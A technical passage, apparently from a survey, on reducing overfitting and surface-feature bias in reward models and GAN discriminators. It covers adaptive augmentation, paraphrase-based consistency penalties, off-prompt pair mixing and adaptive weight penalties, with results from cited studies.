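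Recognizing policies was thus barely better than comparing texts, and even this result was partly due to using a reference response already known to be good. Still, the pretraining helped during reinforcement learning. Dou and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter InternLM policy using reward models with the same fine-tuning, with and without POLAR's pretraining. The policy's average score over 20 benchmarks rose from 56.5 before reinforcement learning to 59.5 without the pretraining and 62.6 with it. Learning to tell policies apart seems to give a reward model useful features, while training on human rankings teaches it which of them matter.

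Surface features still influenced scores after fine-tuning. In one example, the question was how many times "r" appears in "strawberry", and the reference stated that there are three. POLAR's larger version gave a score of −1.3 to a short correct answer with slightly different wording, and −6.5 to a correct answer that listed all the letters first. The incorrect answers all scored below −9.5. The reward model ranked correct answers above incorrect ones, but the harmless change in presentation lowered the score by more than the further drop from the longer correct answer to an incorrect one. This single example is little evidence of how often a difference in style would reverse a ranking.

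### How to tell the three kinds of distinction apart

These experiments suggest a test for a reward model that has just trained on a small recent pool. The test requires three sets of new examples: fresh samples from the policy version that filled the pool, samples from the next version, and pairs of responses that differ in only one surface feature. The table shows what to expect if the reward model relies mainly on one kind of distinction.

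| Main basis of the scores | Fresh samples from the same round | Samples from the next round | Pairs edited in one surface feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample coincidence | Accuracy falls sharply | Accuracy is also poor | Scores change only if the edit happens to affect the coincidence |
| Systematic surface feature | Accuracy holds | The policy has more of the feature, but gold reward does not rise | Scores change consistently |
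| Quality | Accuracy holds | Scores and gold reward rise together | Scores barely change |

The first comparison is the usual test for overfitting. New answers to the training prompts test whether the reward model has memorized particular responses, and answers to new prompts test whether it has memorized the prompts as well. If the reward model was trained on source labels, nobody has to label the fresh samples by hand, but if it was trained on preference labels, the fresh pairs need new judgements. About 200 fresh samples would usually be enough to detect a large drop, because the standard error of an accuracy near 50 percent would be $\sqrt{0.25/200}$, or about 3.5 percentage points.

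Accuracy may miss a partial failure in which the ranking is still right but the gap has narrowed. A version of $r_v$ for policy samples would detect it:

$$r_\pi = \frac{\bar f_{\text{fresh}} - \bar f_{\text{pool}}}{\bar f_{\text{target}} - \bar f_{\text{pool}}}.$$

The three averages are the mean scores of fresh policy samples, policy samples from the pool, and target responses. If the pool averages −2, the target responses average 2, and the fresh samples average 0, then $r_\pi = 0.5$. The policy would recover half of the gap between the pool and target scores just by producing a response that the discriminator had not seen. A value near zero would rule out this reward for novelty.

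Samples from the next round show what the policy learned from the reward. The discriminator's accuracy falls whether the policy has copied the target's length or its correctness, so the fall alone doesn't show which it learned. The gold reward should rise if the policy's answers have become more correct, but not if they have only become longer, unless the gold evaluator also prefers length. Developers can also measure length, formatting and other likely features directly in both rounds.

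Comparing the scores of a response before and after editing one feature shows whether that feature affects the score. A developer could remove the headings, replace some words with synonyms, or add a sentence that repeats an earlier point. The change in score is easiest to interpret relative to the usual spread of scores for one prompt. If scores for the same prompt typically differ by 1 point and removing the headings lowers the score by 0.8, the headings could often determine which response the policy learns from.

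A reward model whose scores don't change under surface edits might also be insensitive to quality, so the test also needs edits that damage quality but preserve style. Changing numbers, as Fanconi and colleagues did, is a good approach for mathematics, and swapping names could serve the same purpose in summaries.

The robot experiments show why no single comparison is enough. The 25 held-out demonstrations revealed that the model had memorized block positions, but they could not have revealed its reliance on the gripper's colour, because the same gripper would appear in all of them. Repainting the gripper in some frames would have revealed that problem. With text, it is harder to change one feature alone. Adding a sentence makes an answer longer, but may also make it clearer or more tedious, so labelers should confirm that the two versions are equally good before anyone treats a difference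 in score as an error.

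## Can adaptive augmentation be carried over to reward models?

Adaptive discriminator augmentation (ADA), introduced by Karras and colleagues, distorts the discriminator's images more often when the discriminator overfits. The idea carries over to reward models, but most of the details have to change. Text needs different distortions, and a reward model that retrains on a small pool needs a better measure of overfitting and a much quicker response to it.

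### How the algorithm works

Karras and colleagues started with 18 kinds of distortion and kept the twelve that move, stretch, turn or recolour an image. Filtering, added noise and blanked-out rectangles helped little. Each image passes through the twelve distortions in a fixed order, and each distortion applies independently with probability $p$. Even at $p = 0.2$, only about $0.8^{12}$, or 7 percent, of images stay unchanged.

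Real and generated images go through the same distortion process. The discriminator trains only on the output of this process, and when the generator trains, its images also go through it before the discriminator scores them.

Training begins with $p = 0$. After every four batches, or 256 images, the algorithm computes $r_t$, which rises as the discriminator gives more of its training images positive scores. The algorithm then raises $p$ by a fixed step if $r_t$ is above 0.6, or lowers it by the same step, though never below zero, if $r_t$ is below 0.6. The step is about 0.0005, so $p$ needs 500,000 images to rise from 0 to 1.

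The best $p$ depends on the size of the dataset. With 2,000 faces, strong augmentation gave the best images. With 10,000, high values of $p$ helped less, and with 140,000, augmentation at any strength made the images worse. The best $p$ also changes during training, so a fixed value tended to be too high at the start and too low at the end. The adaptive rule did better than the best fixed value the researchers found.

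The table gives FID for four small datasets, with StyleGAN2 starting from random weights.

| Dataset | Training images | Without ADA | With ADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces in museum art (MetFaces) | 1,336 | 57.26 | 18.22 |
| Breast cancer tissue | 1,944 | 97.72 | 15.71 |
| Dogs | about 5,000 | 19.37 | 7.40 |
| Wild animals | about 5,000 | 3.48 | 3.05 |

The dog and wild animal datasets are the same size, but ADA helped much more with the dogs. It also helped GANs pretrained on other images, which are closer to a reward model built on a pretrained language model. On MetFaces, it lowered the kernel inception distance of a pretrained StyleGAN2 from 3.16 to 0.81.

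Adaptive control alone does not explain these results. When Karras and colleagues used the same rule to set the strength of dropout instead of augmentation, the images were significantly worse. A reward model would therefore need suitable distortions as well as a good rule for applying them.

### Why the distortions need not leak

A GAN normally learns to reproduce whatever is in its training images. If a developer turns half of the face photographs on their side before training, the generator will produce sideways faces. ADA can avoid this because it distorts generated images in the same way as real ones. The generator succeeds when the two sets match after distortion, which for many distortions is possible only if they matched before.

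Rotation shows when this works. Suppose that, with probability $p$, the algorithm turns an image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, each equally likely. If a share $q$ of the images originally face a certain way, the share afterwards is

$$(1-p)\,q + \frac{p}{4}.$$

The term $p/4$ is the same for every orientation, so the difference between two orientations is multiplied by $1-p$ and disappears only if $p = 1$.

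At $p = 0.8$, a set of upright photographs becomes 40 percent upright and 20 percent each of the other orientations. If a generator made only upside-down faces, its augmented set would be 40 percent upside-down, and the discriminator could detect the difference. At $p = 1$, both sets would have 25 percent of each orientation, so training would not push the generator toward upright faces.

In practice, problems begin before $p$ reaches 1. In Karras and colleagues' experiments, the generated images always faced the right way when $p$ was below about 0.85. Above that, the generator sometimes learned a wrong orientation early in training and only partly corrected it later. They concluded from a similar test with colour changes that leaks are unlikely when $p$ is below about 0.8.

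Sampling noise probably explains part of this. At $p = 0.8$, the difference between orientations is a fifth of its original size, so detecting it takes roughly 25 times as many images. At $p = 0.95$, it takes about 400 times as many.

A distortion can be safe even if it destroys individual images. Karras and colleagues give the example of turning an image black 90 percent of the time. The black images can't be restored, but one can ignore them and study the remaining 10 percent.

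### A limit for rewriting text

The text equivalent of a distortion is a random rewrite, such as a paraphrase or a change of formatting. A short derivation shows that no rewriting applied with probability below one half can completely hide the difference between two sources.

Responses have a maximum length, so there are finitely many of them. Let the vector $q$ list the probability that a source gives each possible response to a prompt, and let $Rq$ be the distribution after rewriting every response. If the rewriting applies with probability $p$, the result is

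$$Aq = (1-p)\,q + p\,Rq.$$

Now let $v$ be the difference between two such distributions, and let $\lVert v \rVert$ be the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Rewriting only moves probability from one text to another. Positive and negative differences may cancel when they land on the same text, but they cannot grow, so $\lVert Rv \rVert \le \lVert v \rVert$. It follows that

$$\lVert Av \rVert \ge (1-p)\lVert v \rVert - p\lVert Rv \rVert \ge (1-2p)\lVert v \rVert.$$

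When $p < 1/2$, the right-hand side is positive for any two different distributions, so they still differ after rewriting. A policy can therefore match the rewritten target only by matching the original target.

For some kinds of rewriting, the limit on $p$ cannot be raised above one half, as a two-item example in Karras and colleagues' appendix shows. In a text version of that example, suppose a response has only two versions, one with British spelling and one with American, and the rewriting swaps them with probability $p$. At $p = 1/2$, every source ends up with half of each, whatever its original mix. At $p = 0.4$, the difference between sources survives but is much smaller. If the target uses British spelling 70 percent of the time and the policy 50 percent, the shares after rewriting are 54 and 50 percent.

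Other rewrites are safe at higher values of $p$. If a rewrite always replaces the response with the same sentence, any $p$ below 1 is safe, as with the black images. However, the guarantee weakens when several rewrites follow one another. Two rewrites with $p = 0.4$ could each shrink a difference to a fifth of its size, leaving 4 percent of it. A small pool already shows only imprecisely how the policy writes, so differences that small would be very hard to learn.

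### Scoring the policy through the same rewriting

When a reward model trains on source labels, the rewriting has to apply to the target's responses, to the policy's responses in the discriminator's training data, and to the responses that the discriminator scores as rewards. Let $t$ be the target's distribution and $\pi$ the policy's. The ideal score of a rewritten response is then $\log(At/A\pi)$, and the policy's average reward is

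$$-\mathrm{KL}(A\pi \,\|\, At).$$

This is highest when $A\pi = At$, which means $\pi = t$ if the rewriting preserves differences.

If a developer rewrites only the target's responses, the ideal score becomes $\log(At/\pi)$ and the policy learns to imitate the rewritten text. For example, if the paraphrasing model often begins answers with "Certainly", the policy will learn to do so too.

Rewriting both classes during training but scoring the policy's original responses can also fail. In the example with two spellings, if the target always uses British spelling, the policy always uses American, and $p = 0.7$, then after rewriting the target's text is 70 percent American and the policy's is 30 percent American. The ideal discriminator gives American spelling a score of $\log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$ and British spelling −0.85. Scoring the policy's original responses with this discriminator rewards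 American spelling, so the policy keeps using it even though the target uses British.

If the responses go through the rewriting before scoring, an American response becomes British 70 percent of the time and earns $0.3 \times 0.85 - 0.7 \times 0.85 = -0.34$ on average. A British response earns +0.34, so the policy learns the right spelling. With $p$ below one half, scoring the original text would favour the right spelling in this example, but that kind of text might still be rare in the discriminator's training data.

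Augmentation is in one way easier for a language model than for an image generator. Karras and colleagues had to build every distortion from differentiable operations, because the generator learns from gradients that pass through them. A policy can be trained from a score alone, so any program or language model can rewrite its samples.

The drawbacks are extra computation and noisier rewards. Every reward may require another call to a paraphrasing model, and one good paraphrase could determine which of the eight responses in a GRPO group scores highest. Averaging the score over four rewrites of each response would halve this noise but require four times as many rewrites.

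### Keeping preference labels true

A source label stays true however much rewriting changes the text. ADA can therefore use distortions that no real photograph would show, such as swapping light and dark. But rewriting an answer can make a preference label false. For example, if a prompt asks for at most 50 words and the preferred answer has 48, a 55-word paraphrase might well be worse than the rejected answer. If half of all pairs are rewritten and the correct preference reverses in 10 percent of those, 5 percent of the training labels become wrong for this reason alone.

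Paraphrasing also requires deciding what counts as quality. If labelers preferred a response because it was clearer, and the paraphrases of both responses are equally clear, the reward model trains on a pair that no longer contains the difference that explains the label. Developers would have to choose rewrites for each task, since removing bold text is probably harmless in an answer about history but not in notes that the user asked to have formatted.

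The argument about leaks also works differently here. A policy trained on preference labels does not try to match a distribution but looks for the response with the highest score. If the reward model scores it through the rewriting, the expected reward for response $y$ is

$$(1-p)\,r(y) + p\,\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim R(y)}[r(y')].$$

Suppose clumsy grammar lowers the score by one point but the paraphrasing model always corrects it. With $p = 0.4$, the policy loses only 0.6 points on average. Scoring the original response would restore the full penalty. Most of the reward model's training texts would also be unaltered if there is a single rewrite and $p$ is below one half. The case for scoring rewritten responses is therefore weaker with preference labels than with source labels.

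### Choosing how much to augment

ADA's measure of overfitting, $r_t$, would often be misleading for a reward model. If a small policy's outputs are easy to tell from those of a much better teacher, $r_t$ is close to 1 even without memorization, and the algorithm would keep raising the augmentation probability $p$. Karras and colleagues set no upper limit on $p$ below 1, and with 2,000 training faces the algorithm ended up distorting images almost all the time. A version for text should cap $p$ below one half unless the developer knows that the rewriting is safe at higher values.

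With preference labels, where training accuracy replaces $r_t$, the target of 0.6 corresponds to an accuracy of 80 percent. If the labels are so noisy that even a perfect judge would agree with only 70 percent of them, a reward model can memorize many wrong labels before its training accuracy reaches 80 percent and the algorithm responds.

For source labels, $r_\pi$ from the previous section is a better guide because it compares fresh responses with those in the pool. Preference labels still require held-out comparisons.

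The algorithm would also have to react faster. Zhu and colleagues' reward models began to overfit after one or two passes. In two passes over a pool of 10,000 examples, ADA's $p$ could rise to only 0.04. A developer would need to use much larger steps, or start at a moderate $p$ and lower it if the reward model learned too slowly.

### Mixing in responses to other prompts

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong et al., 2024) augments preference data without rewriting any text, by adding pairs that contain responses to other prompts. These pairs are meant to teach the reward model to ignore surface features that do not depend on the prompt.

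For each labelled pair, they take two other pairs at random. This gives six responses, two written for the prompt in question and four for other prompts, which can form 15 pairs:

- The original pair keeps its label.
- In eight pairs, only one response was written for the prompt, and it counts as the better one.
- In six pairs, neither response was written for the prompt, and the label is a tie.

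Liu and colleagues give an example in which the longer response wins 80 percent of the original pairs, so a reward model could succeed by counting tokens. In the eight mixed pairs, the longer response wins only half the time on average, because originally preferred and originally rejected responses are equally common among the winners and the losers. Across the nine pairs that have a winner, the longer response therefore wins $(0.8 + 8 \times 0.5)/9$, or about 53 percent of the time.

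The same mixing makes it less useful to memorize individual responses. A preferred response originally appears once, as a winner. After augmentation, it appears in 15 pairs, with five wins, four losses and six ties. A reward model that has only memorized that the response is good, or that relies on a coincidence in the sample, will get many of these pairs wrong.

Augmentation raised accuracy on the RewardBench test from 80.61 to 84.15 percent for a reward model based on Gemma-2-9b-it that reads two responses and picks the better one. Liu and colleagues also trained one policy with the ordinary reward model and another with the augmented one. The second policy scored 8.31 on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, compared with 7.27 for the first. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 52.49 percent, compared with 33.46 percent.

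Liu and colleagues also argue that training on the added pairs removes any causal effect of such surface features on the preference. This conclusion is too strong for a flexible network. A reward model could prefer a relevant response to an irrelevant one, rate two irrelevant responses as tied, and pick the longer of two relevant ones. It would be right on all 14 added pairs and 80 percent of the original ones, yet still reward length during reinforcement learning, when nearly every response is relevant. The added pairs do not rule out this behavior, although the higher length-adjusted win rate suggests that real networks do not fully learn it.

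For a recent pool with 50 labeled pairs, the method would add 700 pairs without further labeling. These would help keep the reward model from relying on coincidences unrelated to the prompt, but they contain no new information about which of two relevant answers is better, unlike the deliberately corrupted solutions that Fanconi and colleagues used.

Liu and colleagues use the same augmentation throughout training. An adaptive version could adjust the share of added pairs based on the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons. One reason not to always use the highest share is that too many added pairs might turn the reward model into a test of relevance.

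### Adjusting a weight penalty

Three years before ADA, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) adjusted a reward model's training in response to its measured overfitting. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, they trained policies for Atari games and simulated robots using people's comparisons of clips one or two seconds long. They held out $1/e$ of the comparisons, about 37 percent, and penalized large weights in the reward model, adjusting the strength of the penalty to keep the held-out loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

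For example, if the training loss is 0.40 and the held-out loss is 0.64, the ratio is 1.6 and the penalty should increase. At the start of training, both losses are near 0.69 and the ratio is close to 1, so the penalty decreases and the network can learn more freely. Unlike $r_t$, this ratio directly compares old examples with new ones, but it requires holding out more than a third of the labels, which is a lot when the pool is small.

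*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) used the same rule and describes it in more detail. At every training step, the penalty grew by 0.1 percent if the held-out loss was more than 50 percent above the training loss, and shrank at the same rate if it was less than 10 percent above. Each round had 6,250 steps, enough for the penalty to double about nine times. ADA's $p$ could rise by only 0.2 over the same number of examples.

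This experiment closely resembles retraining on a small pool. In each round, the reward model trained on 100,000 pairs drawn from at most 6,800 labelled ones. That is about 23 passes over the labels available for fitting late in training, and more than 300 when only the first 500 labels had been collected. Even so, the resulting policies beat plain imitation of human players in seven of nine games.

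The results cannot be attributed to the adaptive penalty alone. Ibarz and colleagues also used dropout and added random noise to the game images, a simple augmentation that does not change which clip shows better play. Both they and Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time. If the reward model gives the preferred clip a probability $P$, the loss uses $0.9P + 0.05$ instead. A wrong label can then add at most $-\log 0.05$, or about 3, to the loss, so memorizing it lowers the loss by less. Christiano and colleagues tested removing the weight penalty but did not compare a fixed penalty with an adaptive one.

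### Deciding when to update the discriminator

A developer can also adjust how often the discriminator trains. In VARL, the method from *Right in the Right Way*, the discriminator trains alone for 20 steps, then updates only when its accuracy on the policy's latest batch is below 80 percent. This is meant to keep the discriminator from becoming too strong for the policy to learn from.

*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade et al., 2025) uses a similar rule for a policy that plays chords to a live melody. Rewarding harmony alone led the policy to repeat a few simple chords, so the paper adds the reward $-\log(1-D)$, where $D$ is the discriminator's estimate that the chords come from real music. For the first 200 steps, the discriminator updates once for every five policy updates. After that, it updates only when the average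 of this reward over the last three policy updates is above 1. A response earns a reward of 1 when $D = 1 - e^{-1}$, or about 0.63, so the discriminator updates only once the policy's chords pass as real fairly often.

The full method produced more varied and more harmonious accompaniment than reinforcement learning without a discriminator, both in simulations and in a study with 12 expert musicians. This result supports using a discriminator but does not isolate the effect of the update rule. Wu and colleagues relied on label smoothing to reduce overfitting, which replaces the labels 1 and 0 with slightly less extreme values.

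Update rules of this kind and ADA respond very differently to memorization. Suppose a discriminator has memorized its pool, with 100 percent accuracy on the policy's old responses and 60 percent on new ones. The table shows what each method would do.

| Method | What it measures | What happens after memorization |
|---|---|---|
| ADA | Scores of training examples | Augmentation increases |
| Adaptive weight penalty | Held-out loss relative to training loss | The penalty increases |
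| VARL | Accuracy on the policy's latest batch | The discriminator trains more |
| Music accompaniment | Reward for recent policy samples | The discriminator trains more if the reward passes 1 |

More training is a good remedy if it includes new samples, as it does in VARL and in the music experiments, because the discriminator then learns from the responses it misjudged. Training this way also limits the danger of freezing the discriminator, since a policy that begins to exploit it will lower its accuracy or raise the reward, which triggers an update. But if a developer keeps training on the same small pool, accuracy on new responses may stay low, and the rule will trigger still more passes over the memorized responses.

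### Mislabeling some of the policy's responses

Jiang and colleagues developed adaptive pseudo augmentation for GANs. With probability $p$, it replaces a real image in the discriminator's training data with a generated one labelled "real", rather than distorting images. The rule for adjusting $p$ is nearly the same as in ADA, usually with the same target of 0.6. Jiang and colleagues report results comparable to or better than ADA's, and further gains from combining the two.

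The false labels make the discriminator less confident, but they do not change what the generator should learn. Jiang and colleagues prove that, with an ideal discriminator, the generator still does best by matching the real data exactly. The effect on the score follows from their formula for the ideal discriminator. If $\alpha$ is the average share of false labels among the "real" examples, the ideal score changes from $\log(t/\pi)$ to

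$$\log\!\left((1-\alpha)\,\frac{t}{\pi} + \alpha\right).$$

The new score ranks responses in the same order as the old one and is still zero when $t = \pi$, but it cannot fall below $\log \alpha$, which is −1.39 when $\alpha = 0.25$.

This method would be easier to use with source labels than ADA because it needs no paraphrasing model and so cannot introduce a paraphraser's stylistic patterns. Its main drawback is that it shrinks the score differences between poor responses. If the target is 100 times less likely than the policy to write one response and 10 times less likely to write another, the two ideal scores normally differ by 2.30 points, but by only 0.23 with $\alpha = 0.25$. A weak policy would get little guidance from such small differences, especially if the discriminator's errors were larger.

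For a small recent pool, the false labels would have to go to responses from that pool. The same response would then appear under both labels, and a discriminator that memorized the pool would minimize its loss by giving that response a score of $\log \alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.25$, a memorized response would score about −1.4 instead of perhaps −5. A new response from the same policy could still score higher just for being unfamiliar, but by much less.

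## Does consistency regularization help, and what does it cost?

Consistency regularization trains a discriminator or reward model to give nearly the same score to an example and to an altered copy of it. It has improved GANs and made reward models less sensitive to wording. However, a scorer trained to ignore an alteration can no longer stop the generator or policy from producing it.

### The penalty in GANs

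Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Consistency Regularization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, borrowed the idea from semi-supervised learning, where a classifier should give the same answer for an unlabelled image and a slightly altered copy. For a random alteration $T$, they add this term to the discriminator's loss:

$$\lambda\,\lVert D(x) - D(T(x)) \rVert^2.$$

Here $x$ is a real image, $D(x)$ is the raw score (written $f(x)$ above), and the weight $\lambda$ is usually 10. If an image scores 2.0 and its altered copy scores 1.5, the penalty is $10 \times 0.5^2 = 2.5$. In most of their experiments, $T$ shifts the image by a few pixels and flips it at random. The generator's loss does not change.

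With the same code and settings, the penalty improved BigGAN's FID from 20.42 to 11.48 on CIFAR-10 and from 7.75 to 6.66 on ImageNet. But reduced overfitting does not seem to be the main reason. Zhang and colleagues also trained a GAN on altered real images without the penalty. Its discriminator did as well on held-out images as the one trained with the penalty, but the GAN's FID was no better than that of a GAN trained on unaltered images. They suggest that the penalty helps by giving the discriminator a more meaningful internal representation of images.

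The comparison is somewhat unfair to augmentation because the researchers altered only the real images, so the generator learned to imitate shifted photographs. ADA avoids this problem. Even so, the result is a warning for small recent pools, since a method can greatly improve a GAN without doing much to reduce memorization.

*Improved Consistency Regularization for GANs* (Zhao, Singh and colleagues, 2020) found that penalizing only real images can cause augmentation artifacts to appear in generated images. When $T$ blacked out a large square, 66 percent of the generated images contained black rectangles. The penalty had trained the discriminator to score a real photograph with a rectangle as highly as one without, so rectangles could make a generated image look more real to the discriminator.

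Their remedy, balanced consistency regularization, applies the same penalty to generated images. With equal weights for real and generated images, only about 1 percent of the outputs had rectangles. With shifts and flips, BigGAN's FID improved from 11.48 to 10.54 on CIFAR-10 and from 6.66 to 6.24 on ImageNet. The extra benefit is uncertain, however, because Zhang and colleagues had earlier penalized both kinds of image on CIFAR-10 and got a worse FID, 12.51.

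### Why the balanced penalty still leaks

ADA avoids leaks when its distortions meet the no-leak condition, but the balanced penalty has no such safeguard. A discriminator trained to ignore $T$ scores the generator's unaltered images, so the score hardly changes if the generator produces images that already look shifted or rotated.

In the earlier spelling example, the target uses British spelling 70 percent of the time and the policy 50 percent. Without a penalty, the ideal discriminator scores British spelling $\log(0.7/0.5) = 0.34$ and American spelling $\log(0.3/0.5) = -0.51$, a difference of 0.85. If $T$ swaps the spelling and both penalties have a weight of 10, minimizing the total loss leaves a difference of only about 0.0025. British spelling still scores higher, but a real discriminator's errors would be much larger than this difference. With ADA at $p = 0.4$, the difference in average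 reward would be about 0.03, which is also small but more than ten times as large.

Karras and colleagues observed this leak when they trained a GAN on 5,000 faces with the balanced penalty, using shifts as the alteration. The average of 10,000 generated images was much blurrier than the average of the real photographs, because the generated faces had moved around in the frame. With ADA, the two averages matched. When the balanced penalty used a $T$ that rotated images by up to 45 degrees, the generator produced tilted faces.

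This seems to conflict with the disappearance of the black rectangles. A likely explanation is that balancing removes the reward for an alteration without penalizing it. A generator is unlikely to draw rectangles unless they raise its score, but it has to place a face somewhere in the frame, and that position can drift if nothing constrains it.

Karras and colleagues still found the method highly effective when data were only moderately scarce, and its gains largely added to those of ADA. They conclude that it works much like ordinary dataset augmentation, so $T$ should include only changes that would be acceptable in the output. For example, mirror images of faces are usually fine, but upside-down faces are not.

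### A penalty for reward models

For a reward model trained on preference labels, $T$ can be a rewrite that preserves meaning. The loss for one labelled pair becomes

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big) + \alpha\sum_{y \in \{y_w,\,y_l\}}\big(r(x,y)-r(x,T(y))\big)^2.$$

The second term does not use the preference label, so a developer could also apply it to thousands of unlabelled responses from the current policy, which is useful when labels are scarce. But a reward model that gives every response the same score incurs no penalty from this term, so the model can learn what makes a response good only from the labelled pairs.

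The consistency penalty also requires more of the rewrites than augmentation does. If a developer augments the data by rewriting both responses in a pair, the label stays correct as long as the better response remains better, but the penalty assumes that each rewrite is exactly as good as its original. Language models don't always produce such rewrites. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, asked people to check 210 machine-written paraphrases of instructions for robots, and at least one of two annotators found a change of meaning in 25 of them, or 12 percent. A panel of three language models caught 24 of the 25 but also rejected 17 paraphrases that the annotators had accepted. A developer could use a similar filter before applying the penalty.

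The linear scorer described earlier, with its 10,000 incidental features, can illustrate how much the penalty might help with sample coincidences. Suppose that paraphrasing changes 9,000 of these features at random and that the penalty reduces their weights to zero without affecting the quality feature. Accuracy on new pairs then rises from $\Phi(\sqrt{n/10{,}000})$ to $\Phi(\sqrt{n/1000})$. With 50 labelled pairs, this is an increase from only 53 to 59 percent, but with 2,000 it is an increase from 67 to 92 percent. In this simple model, as in the GAN experiments, the penalty helps most when data are moderately scarce.

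The other 1,000 features would be properties that paraphrasing doesn't change, such as which examples an answer uses. A flexible network could also keep its memorized scores and extend them to the paraphrases in its training data.

### reWordBench

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of penalty on reward models. They first built a benchmark by altering RewardBench examples in 28 ways that should not change which response is better, such as paraphrasing, introducing typos, adding quotation marks and renaming variables in code. Leading reward models did much worse on the altered examples, sometimes worse than chance. In RewardBench's math problems, the correct solution always puts its answer in a box and the incorrect one always puts it under a heading. Swapping these formats could reduce accuracy from over 95 percent to 73 percent.

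They then trained three reward models on responses with numerical ratings instead of preference labels. The first was trained in the standard way. The second also learned from paraphrases of the responses, each given the original's rating. The third had a consistency penalty between each response and its paraphrase, with a weight of 10. The table shows the percentage of pairs each model ranked correctly before and after the alterations.

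| Type of example | Standard | Paraphrases as extra data | Consistency penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 78.3 | 93.0 → 80.8 | 90.5 → 82.6 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6 → 54.1 | 67.5 → 54.6 | 66.4 → 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 75.3 | 79.8 → 72.6 | 78.9 → 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 65.9 | 85.2 → 67.0 | 84.9 → 69.1 |

The penalty roughly halved the drop in accuracy from original to altered examples in both chat categories, but partly because accuracy on the original examples fell. Accuracy on altered examples rose by 3 to 4 points in three categories and fell by about 2 points in safety. Accuracy on the original examples fell in every category, by 1.7 to 5.7 points.

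Wu and colleagues trust the altered examples more because overfitting may inflate scores on the original benchmark. That is reasonable for the boxed answers. But these three models did not train on RewardBench, so memorization cannot explain why the standard model did better on its original examples. Some of the lost accuracy may reflect a real loss of sensitivity to quality.

The reward model trained only on paraphrases, but it also became more robust to other alterations. Its robustness to paraphrases improved less consistently. On difficult chat, paraphrasing reduced accuracy by 6.4 points with the penalty and 6.6 without it, and on reasoning the drop was slightly larger with the penalty. Perhaps the penalty mostly makes the score less sensitive to changes of any kind.

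Regularization also helped when the reward model was used to select responses. Wu and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. They also fine-tuned a model on responses selected this way. Llama 3 70B, acting as judge, preferred the results from the regularized reward model to those from the standard one in up to 59 percent of comparisons. Among pairs whose lengths differed by at most three tokens, the win rates in three settings were 58, 57 and 52 percent. Each setting had only 100 to 250 such pairs, so the last figure could easily be chance. Llama 3 70B had also written the paraphrases used in training, which may have favoured the regularized model.

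These tests optimize only weakly against the reward model. Choosing the best of 64 responses moves the output distribution by a KL divergence of at most $\log 64 - 63/64$, or about 3.2. The policy could not drift gradually towards whatever the reward model ignored, so the experiment provides little evidence about leaks.

Jeung and colleagues found a related pattern in models that score a robot's progress on a task from a recording. When the instructions were reworded most thoroughly, GPT-5.1 gave the same recording both a failing and a passing score in 30 percent of cases. A much smaller model trained specifically to score robots did so in 8.6 percent. Among models with similar average errors, those that gave more consistent scores also selected better recordings. This correlation between models doesn't test the penalty, but it suggests that consistency has some value beyond average accuracy.

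### The cost of ignoring length

In the earlier example, long answers had a 1.25-point advantage because humans wrote them 60 percent of the time and the policy only 30 percent. Making the discriminator's score completely independent of length removes this advantage. But if the policy later writes long answers 90 percent of the time, an ordinary discriminator would give long answers $\log(0.6/0.9) = -0.41$ and short answers $\log(0.4/0.1) = 1.39$. This 1.79-point advantage would have moved the policy back toward shorter answers, and the change removes it too.

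Preference labels lead to a similar problem. Suppose that labelers add 0.5 points for a useful extra sentence and subtract 0.2 for each repetitive one. An answer with one useful extra sentence and four repetitive ones loses 0.3 points overall, but a reward model that ignores padding raises its score by 0.5. Training the policy with that reward model then doesn't discourage repetition.

Both examples are inferences about what would happen if the reward did not depend on length at all. The closest experiments weakened the effect of length by other methods, and their policies did not start padding responses freely.

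*A Long Way to Go* (2023) balanced the reward model's training data so that, for any given difference in length, the longer answer was preferred as often as the shorter one. On a dataset of technical questions, the paper reports that the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.55 to −0.09. The policy's answers averaged 203 tokens before reinforcement learning, 257 after training with the ordinary reward model, and 148 after training with the balanced one. A simulated judge preferred the shorter answers 57 percent of the time. However, balancing also lowered the reward model's accuracy from 70 to 61.9 percent. On a second dataset, accuracy fell to 52.6 percent, barely better than chance, and on a third, the reward model still strongly favoured long answers.

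*ODIN* (2024) gives the reward model two outputs, one that tracks response length and one that correlates with it as little as possible, and discards the first before reinforcement learning. According to the paper, this makes a separate length penalty unnecessary. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model may be part of the reason, because strengthening it in the same experiments limited the growth in length, though it also reduced the policy's win rate.

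Even methods designed to remove a preference for length may leave much of it in place. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, trained a small classifier to guess from the reward model's hidden states which of two responses was longer, and penalized the reward model when the classifier succeeded. The correlation between length and reward fell only from 0.533 to 0.468. The policy's answers averaged 679 tokens, compared with 754 for the baseline.

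Their method came much closer to removing the effect of formatting on scores. They added a small share of false labels to the training data, including pairs in which a bold response was labeled better than the same response without bold. An ordinary reward model then scored the bold version higher 89 percent of the time, compared with 51.2 percent for a model trained with the penalty. Li and colleagues warn that stricter methods, which force the scores of preferred and rejected responses to have similar distributions, can erase real differences between them.

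### Features that hold across data sources

Consistency regularization requires the developer to choose what the scorer should ignore. Causal-invariance regularization instead tries to find unreliable features by comparing data from several settings, and favours features that predict the label equally well in all of them. Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023), in *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, apply it to the discriminator in adversarial imitation. If $L_e$ is the discriminator's loss in setting $e$, the regularized loss is

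$$\sum_e \left[ L_e(f) + \lambda \left( \frac{d}{dw} L_e(w f)\Big|_{w=1} \right)^{2} \right].$$

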